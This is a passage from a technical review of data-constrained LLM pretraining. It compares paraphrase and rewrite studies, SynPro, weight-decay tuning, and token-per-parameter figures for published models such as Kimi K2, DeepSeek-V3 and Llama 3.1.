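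The size of the gain also depends on the corpus. On DCLM, another filtered web collection, Roberts and colleagues estimated a best share of rewritten text of about 8 per cent and a gain of 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 on FineWeb-Edu. Both gains come from experiments with ample text and exclude the compute used for rewriting, so they don't show how much a same-corpus rewriter would help on a small sample of DCLM. Without any rewrites, DCLM gave lower losses than FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that rewriting helps less when the original text is better suited to the test.

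### The 22-billion-parameter run

Roberts and colleagues present their largest run as evidence against the projection that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 76 billion tokens, of which 32 per cent were rewrites by SmolLM2-1.7B. Its average loss on Paloma was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on as many tokens of natural text. It also predicted 10 of Paloma's 16 sources better than SmolLM2-1.7B did, although it was trained with about a tenth of the computation.

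The result contradicts one assumption in Qin and colleagues' law, that a derived token is never more useful than a fresh one, because replacing fresh text with rewrites lowered the loss.

But the law's forecast was about what paraphrases add once a corpus has run out. The 22-billion-parameter models had enough fresh text that they never repeated any, so the run didn't test whether rewrites can make up for a shortage. At about 3.5 training tokens per parameter, the models were undertrained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. This was deliberate, because the number of tokens came from the compute-optimal split that Roberts and colleagues had fitted to smaller runs.

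The studies also evaluated models on different kinds of text. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents from the same collection as their training text, while Paloma includes much that FineWeb-Edu covers poorly. A third of the 22-billion-parameter model's improvement came from programming languages, where its loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte. Its average loss across eight sources of web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and scientific papers fell only from 0.797 to 0.791. A large model therefore gained little from an outside rewriter on text like its training corpus, much as Qin and colleagues would expect.

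The same-corpus experiments would be a better test of the projection, but they stop at 3 billion parameters. For a model of that size with 5 billion tokens, Qin and colleagues' formula gives ceilings of about 5.9 for repetition and 3.9 for paraphrasing, so it predicts that paraphrases still help, as Roberts and colleagues found. The two laws begin to disagree at sizes where neither study has trained models on a scarce corpus.

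### Joining rewrites into longer documents

In their experiments with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to use a fixed set of rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. About three quarters of the training text came from a stream containing the rewrites and one copy of each original, and the rest was natural text. Loss fell as they added rewrites but had nearly levelled off by 32 per document, where it reached the 3.41 described earlier.

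Mixing the rewrites at random discards the information that several of them share a source. Kim and colleagues therefore joined them into what they call megadocs, using two methods named stitching and latent thoughts. Stitching places all the rewrites of a document one after another, followed by the original. Latent thoughts cuts the original into pieces and inserts, at each cut, a passage explaining how the next piece follows from what came before.

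| Training text | Data efficiency with 32 generated passages per document |
| --- | --- |
| Natural text, repeated | 1 |
| Rewrites in random order | 1.48 |
| Rewrites stitched together | 1.64 |
| Originals with latent thoughts | 1.80 |

These factors are in addition to the gains from tuning weight decay and the number of epochs. Stitching uses the same rewrites as the second row, so new information can't explain the difference between 1.48 and 1.64. The difference must come from the order of the text, or from the training that order makes possible. With the best settings for 32 passages, a model could train for five times as many steps on megadocs before overfitting. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings that suited unordered rewrites, an advantage remained but stopped growing with the number of rewrites.

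Stitched text worked better with the original document at the end than at the beginning. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from recovering a detailed document from less detailed rewrites than from the easier task of summarising it, in line with the theory of epiplexity. Stitching also resembles SBP, since the model learns to predict one document after seeing related ones.

The largest factor, 1.80, is also the one most likely to reflect knowledge borrowed from Llama, because Kim and colleagues instructed Llama to supply missing background knowledge when it generated latent thoughts. They acknowledge this concern but argue that outside knowledge is not the main cause of the gains, because a student with 1.5 billion parameters benefited more than one with 300 million. A more capable student should have benefited less if the gains came only from the rewriter's superiority.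 But a larger student can also absorb more of Llama's knowledge, and it overfits more easily on 200 million tokens, so the result is consistent with several explanations.

In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on its own rewrites of the books used to test EntiGraph. Repeating the original books raised its accuracy by up to 3.5 per cent, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites raised it by 16.6 per cent. Rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter model were not useful, and those from a 70-billion-parameter model were little better than those from the 8-billion-parameter one. Because Llama wrote its own rewrites, the 16.6 per cent gain can't have come from learning from a stronger model, although Llama had already trained on a great deal of other text.

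### SynPro

In the other methods, the rewriter does not adapt to what the model in training has learned. SynPro, the method in Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, updates the rewriter as training proceeds. It works in rounds:

1. The model trains on the natural text and the rewrites made so far until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
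2. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, adjusts the rewriter.
3. The new rewriter produces another set of rewrites, which join the training text.

The rewriter either rephrases a document or turns it into another form, such as a question and answer. It is rewarded for clarity, faithfulness to the source, and influence, meaning that a rewrite should help the model with what it has not yet learned. To estimate influence with little compute, Yu and Xiong train a copy of the model on the reference set and measure how much this lowers the loss on the rewrite. If the loss falls, training on the rewrite should also lower the loss on the reference set.

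Most of the models trained on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, or two tokens per parameter. The main baseline repeated the natural text until loss on the reference set stopped improving. Of the three other baselines, one repeated only the best-written documents, one chose documents by their influence, and one used rewrites without the influence reward. The table gives average percentage accuracy on nine question-answering tests. The models in the fresh-text column trained on as many tokens as the SynPro models, but all of their text was natural and none of it was repeated.

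| Parameters | Natural tokens | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh text | Ratio of effective tokens, SynPro to repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 43.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 3.4 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 47.3 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 3.4 |

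Effective tokens are the amount of fresh text that would give the same accuracy in a single epoch. In a more direct comparison from the table, SynPro scored slightly higher with 0.4 billion natural tokens than repetition did with 1.2 billion, making it about three times as data-efficient on these tests.

The gain looks smaller when measured by loss. SynPro lowered the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out text of the same kind from 2.855 to 2.771. Kim and colleagues' curve for converting loss into an equivalent amount of text would put the data efficiency at about 1.5, compared with 3.7 when measured by accuracy. The conversion is rough because they fitted the curve to other models, but the result is nearly the same as the factor for their own unordered rewrites.

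Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the rewrites. Many are questions with answers, and the reference set, FLAN, is a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Both prepare a model for question-answering tests in a way that ordinary web pages do not. This would also explain how SynPro beat models trained on far more human writing.

SynPro's usual rewriter was built from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an outside model. Yu and Xiong also built one from their own 400-million-parameter model, after using FLAN to teach it to follow instructions. With this rewriter and 0.8 billion natural tokens, the ratio to repetition fell only from 5.2 to 4.8, so the outside rewriter's knowledge was not essential. The models that scored the rewrites for quality and faithfulness still came from outside, and one was trained on 10,000 judgements by Google's Gemini.

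Faithfulness to the sources mattered a good deal in these experiments, as removing the reward for it cut the ratio from 5.2 to 2.1. A model judged 96 per cent of the reformatted texts faithful, compared with 35 per cent before reinforcement learning. The same model supplied the reward, so the 96 per cent may be too high, though a separate count of names carried over from the sources also improved. Roberts and colleagues obtained gains from rewrites with obvious errors, but they measured loss on broad collections of text, where a false but fluent statement does less damage than on a test of facts.

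### Rewrites with and without tuned weight decay

A developer gains little by rewriting training text if stronger weight decay would have prevented the same overfitting. The studies differ greatly in how well they test this possibility.

| Study | Source of the rewrites | Weight decay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues | Outside model | Tuned, from 0.1 to 1.6 | Paraphrases beat repetition only for small models or scarce text |
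| Kim and colleagues | Outside model | Tuned, from 0.1 to 1.6 | Data efficiency of 1.48 to 1.80 over tuned repetition |
| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion tokens | Model trained on the same corpus | No tuning reported | Lower loss than the best natural-only run at every size |
| Yu and Xiong | Outside model, or the model's own earlier version | No value reported | 3.4 to 8.6 times the effective tokens of repetition |

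Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence on whether text from an outside rewriter can replace weight decay. Adding the rewrites improved on a baseline with tuned weight decay, and it also lowered the weight decay that worked best. In the earlier experiments on tuned regularisation, a model of the same size did best at 1.6 without any rewrites. The best value was 0.8 with two to eight rewrites per document, and 0.4 with 16 or 32. Even 0.4 is four times the usual 0.1, so rewrites partly replace weight decay and partly add to it.

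The comparison by Qin and colleagues is less favourable to rewriting. They tuned weight decay in detail at two model sizes and searched near those values at the others, and found that more repetition needed stronger decay. At 20 tokens per parameter, well-regularised repetition beat paraphrasing for every model larger than about 190 million parameters. At 600 million parameters and low ratios, the difference was too small to be sure of. Each paraphrasing run used the originals only once, so the experiments show that paraphrases are a poor substitute for repetition at those sizes, but don't test how much paraphrases would add to repetition.

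Roberts and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on a model with 156 million parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens, then scaled them up by formula. They report no separate search for the runs that repeated 5 billion tokens up to 24 times. In their scaling law, most of the advantage of rewriting comes from the penalty for repeated text, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* found that strong weight decay cut this kind of penalty by about 70 per cent. Stronger regularisation would therefore probably have improved the models Roberts and colleagues trained only on natural text, and lowered the best share of rewrites. SynPro's large ratios may be overstated for the same reason, although stopping each run when the loss on the reference set levelled off protected its baseline from the worst overfitting.

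No published experiment combines a rewriter trained on the same corpus with tuned weight decay. The closest experiment used self-distillation, which lowered the loss of a well-regularised model. Kim and colleagues later found that this gain disappears in ensembles, as Allen-Zhu and Li's theory would suggest. The estimated loss limit was 3.32 for an ensemble of self-distilled models and 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary ones. Llama's rewrites lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so they provide a benefit that neither weight decay nor ensembling does, though some of it may come from Llama's outside knowledge.

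## What published training runs show about the largest models

The controlled experiments on scarce text all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but Yang's forecast is about the largest models. Some developers of large models publish how many training tokens they used, and these figures help test Yang's third premise, that the largest models will be severely undertrained.

### Tokens per parameter

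The table includes one dense model, Llama 3.1 405B. The others are sparse, so they process each token with only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. Meta published the figures for Llama, DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba for Qwen3 and Z.ai for GLM-5. The rest come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), its successor *Kimi K2.5* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) from the Korean company SK Telecom, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

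| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 153 | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 15 | 475 |
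| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 29 | 940 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 710 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 12 | 250 |
| AliceAI 80B | 2026 | 80 | 3 | 17.5 | 219 | 5,800 |

The figure for Kimi K2.5 includes the tokens that Kimi K2 had already processed, plus about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The figure for AliceAI covers only the first and longest stage of its training.

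Llama 3.1 405B was trained on almost twice the text that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires. Meta estimated from scaling experiments that the best ratio for its compute budget was about 40, so by that estimate the model was very close to compute-optimal.

Whether the sparse models are undertrained depends on whether we count total or active parameters. By total parameters, Kimi K2 is somewhat undertrained, A.X K2 also falls short of the rule of 20, and DeepSeek-V3 barely meets it. By active parameters, every sparse model in the table was trained on at least twelve times the compute-optimal amount of text, and Kimi K2 on 24 times that amount.

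Small models are trained far past the compute-optimal point by any estimate. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, about 850 per parameter. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, processed 11.2 trillion tokens before its final tuning, about 3,700 per parameter.

These ratios are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens under its own scheme, which sometimes merges several words into one token. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under other developers' schemes.

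A more serious problem is that the training token counts include repeated and synthesised text. Whether a model is undertrained in Yang's sense depends on how many distinct tokens it was trained on. The table therefore gives upper limits on how much distinct human writing each model had.

### Which parameters count in a sparse model

A sparse model contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that every token shares. The Kimi Team tested how much the idle experts contribute by training small models with eight active experts each and varying the total number.

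More experts lowered the loss at the same computation per token. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times less computation than one with 8 times as many, 1.39 times less than one with 16 times as many, and 1.15 times less than one with 32 times as many. Each doubling of the number of experts therefore reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2.

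The Hoffmann law can be used to convert this saving into an effective size. Suppose a sparse model performs like a dense one with k times its active parameters. It then needs as many tokens as the dense model to reach a given loss, but only 1/k as many operations, so the measured saving is an estimate of k. Under this assumption, increasing the number of experts sixfold, from a ratio of 8 to 48, has the same effect as multiplying the active parameters by 1.69.

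If the saving per doubling also held between a dense model and a ratio of 8, which the Kimi Team did not test, Kimi K2 would perform like a dense model about three times its active size. Such a model would have about 100 billion parameters and 155 training tokens per parameter, nearly eight times the rule of 20. The estimate relies on small experiments, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for Kimi K2 to be undertrained. With the corrected Hoffmann constants, a dense model of that size trained on 15.5 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.072 and a data term of 0.031, so it would gain more from extra parameters than from extra text.

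Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, later built a much larger one. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Its Hugging Face model card gives no token count. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 56 trillion tokens if all its parameters counted, about 2 trillion if only the active ones did, and about 7 trillion by the effective-size estimate. Only the 56 trillion figure exceeds the 13 to 52 trillion tokens of usable text in Common Crawl.

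DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 32 trillion training tokens based on total parameters or about 1 trillion based on active parameters, and neither figure exceeds that range.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 and A.X K2 show that larger models are not always trained on more tokens. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, whose design drew on published scaling laws for sparse models. A.X K2 followed later that year with a third more parameters and about a fifth fewer training tokens. The drop could reflect a shortage of good text, a limited budget or stricter filtering, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

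### What a budget of 10^26 operations implies

The large sparse models in the table each took roughly 2 to 7 × 10^24 operations to train, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. The leading American laboratories have much larger budgets but publish far less about them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train.

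With 20 tokens per parameter, the training computation is

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so a budget of 10^26 operations gives N = √(10^26/120), or about 0.91 trillion parameters, and about 18 trillion tokens. The true need was probably lower. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and many of the models used considerably less than the limit.

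The answer depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The next table uses the same budget of 10^26 and counts only active parameters for sparse models.

| Tokens per parameter | Basis for the ratio | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Low end of Besiroglu and colleagues' range | 2.0 | 8 |
| 20 | Rule of 20 | 0.91 | 18 |
| 40 | High end of Besiroglu and colleagues' range | 0.65 | 26 |
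| 60 | An outsider's guess for a sparse model | 0.53 | 32 |
| 475 | Kimi K2's ratio | 0.19 | 89 |

Vladimir Nesov guessed 60 in a comment on backslashN's post. Every row but the last falls within or below the estimated range for the supply of filtered Common Crawl. A developer with this budget could therefore train a compute-optimal model without repeating text if its filtered corpus was near the middle of that range.

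The last row shows a different kind of shortage, which affects developers who overtrain a small model to make it cheap to run. At Kimi K2's ratio, a compute budget of 10^26 FLOP would take 89 trillion tokens, which is more than filtered Common Crawl contains. The resulting model would still be overtrained by the standard of Hoffmann and colleagues, even if much of its text were repeated, so a shortage of text need not leave a model undertrained.

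For models at the limit Kaplan gave, a shortage of general web text looks like a future problem. If computation grows fourfold a year and the need for text doubles, that need rises from 18 trillion tokens to the top of the Common Crawl range after about a year and a half, and to 200 trillion, the top of the range for the filtered index, after about three and a half years. But a laboratory with only 13 trillion usable tokens, the low end of the Common Crawl range, would already be slightly short.

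Grok 4's estimated need of 40 trillion tokens suggests that the largest runs are closer to the limit than this. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. At 20 tokens per parameter, those runs would need 32 and 71 trillion tokens. These guesses deserve little weight, since Anthropic has just reported that outsiders usually overestimate its training compute.

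The growth rate is also less certain than it looked. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up even without much larger training runs. If laboratories can improve their models this way, they have less reason to make them so large that text runs out. But an algorithm that needs fewer operations per token would make text run out sooner, because the same amount of compute could process more tokens.

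### What developers report about repeated and synthesised text

Developers already treat good text as scarce, even though the arithmetic suggests enough text exists overall. *Kimi K2* justifies its training methods by citing "the increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data". It also warns, in line with Yang's argument, that repeating such data risks overfitting.

The shortage is most obvious in languages other than English. The developers of Solar Open, a Korean model, had too little high-quality Korean text, so they generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 19.7 trillion training tokens, so synthetic text would make up 23 per cent if the model saw each token once. The synthetic share rose to 64 per cent in later phases, when the developers also raised the quality of the other text.

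That is well above the shares that worked best in Yang's experiments (12.5 to 37.5 per cent). But the two kinds of synthetic text differ, so the comparison does not show that the best share is higher in large models. Solar Open's synthetic data came from an earlier model by the same company and from other openly available models. SK Telecom likewise used "stronger open-source models" as well as its own to generate new text for A.X K2. Text from these models can contain knowledge that the corpus lacks, which Yang's method rules out.

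SK Telecom also mixed instructions and answers into the later stages of A.X K2's pretraining to prepare the model to act as an assistant. Such text can be useful even to a developer with unlimited web pages, so its presence in a training mix is not evidence of a shortage of web text.

### Kimi K2's comparison of repetition with rephrasing

In a small comparison, the Kimi Team trained an early version of Kimi K2 further on a collection of Wikipedia text in three different ways, then tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

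| Rephrasings of each text | Epochs | SimpleQA accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 23.76 |
| 1 | 10 | 27.39 |
| 10 | 1 | 28.94 |

Training once on each of ten rephrasings beat training ten times on the original text by 5.2 percentage points. If the rephrasings were about as long as the originals, both runs processed a similar amount of text, so longer training does not explain the gain.

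The middle row makes the result harder to explain as regularisation. Repeating a single rephrasing ten times produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points, although a model can memorise a repeated rephrasing much as it memorises a repeated original. Using ten different rephrasings instead added only 1.6 points. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen could by itself change the difference between two scores by about one point.

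Something other than variety must therefore explain much of the gain. The rephrasing may have put facts in a form closer to the test questions, or the rewriting model may have added knowledge of its own. The second row's ten epochs may also have included the original texts, which would have given the model two versions of each. Readers can't tell from the Kimi Team's description which of these happened, if any.

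The test measured recall of facts, so it is closer to the EntiGraph experiment than to a measurement of held-out loss. It also had no baseline with fewer epochs or retuned weight decay. If ten epochs were too many for the original text, stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap, as it did in Roberts and colleagues' experiments.

For the full training run, the Kimi Team rephrased each of its large knowledge collections at most twice. It rewrote long documents in pieces, giving the rewriting model the earlier pieces as context, and separately compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. The team also rewrote mathematical documents as "learning notes" and translated other mathematical documents into English. Translation is unusual because it gives an English-language model material that an English corpus would not contain.

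The Moonshot AI team was cautious about relying on rephrasing for further growth. It named factual errors, unintended toxicity and the difficulty of covering many kinds of sources as open problems. The company's largest published use of rephrasing is therefore a limited supplement to a corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens, rather than a replacement for new text.

### How much better data has been worth

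Developers can also get more from a given amount of text by choosing it better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains from better data from those due to improvements in the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public corpus and a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. They trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years, using up to 10^19 operations per run.

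They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed collection would favour whichever corpus resembled it most. To reach a given score, models trained on the oldest data needed 12.0 times as much computation as those trained on the newest, and the oldest model recipe needed 3.7 times as much as the newest. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since a simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

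This shows that the text a developer chooses can matter more than the design of the model, but it is little evidence about whether text is scarce. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest corpus, dates from 2019 and has about 9 billion, enough for a run of that size without repetition. The gain of 12.0 comes from better text, including better filtering of text that earlier developers already had.

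Filtering also makes a shortage worse, because it discards text. Patel and Han point out that a developer who filters aggressively has to repeat the remaining text for dozens of epochs, and they cite evidence that a larger corpus of lower average quality then works better. They suspect that large models depend less on careful selection, because these models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Their largest runs used one ten-millionth of the computation in the limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models, so the factor of 12.0 may not hold at that scale.

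If most past progress came from better data, progress could slow once developers have little left to improve in a fixed stock of web pages. Synthetic text might prevent this, but Patel and Han did not test whether it would.

### What the published figures leave out

Laboratories usually keep the amount of computation they use for training secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a downside. But a limit on operations does not determine how many parameters a model has, how many tokens it trained on or how many of those were distinct. As the table of ratios shows, one model trained with 10^26 operations could have used 8 trillion tokens and another 89 trillion.

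Anthropic and OpenAI have also published how their pretraining losses changed over time, and Kaplan shows a decline for both. This is evidence that a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving. But new text, more epochs on old text, synthesised documents, larger models or better algorithms could each lower the loss, so the decline doesn't show which of these a laboratory relied on.

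Developers who publish token counts mostly build open models with smaller budgets, so the runs in the first table are not a fair sample of the largest ones. Dense models, which Yang's arithmetic describes, are even rarer. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, would have to be about 25 times larger to match the 10-trillion-parameter example.

Even complete figures would not isolate the effect of synthetic text. Kimi K2 used rephrased text, but it also used a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and more experts than DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K3* reports a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, but attributes it jointly to changes in design, training and data. When a model trained on a large share of synthetic text succeeds, its success shows only that the synthetic text did not ruin it.
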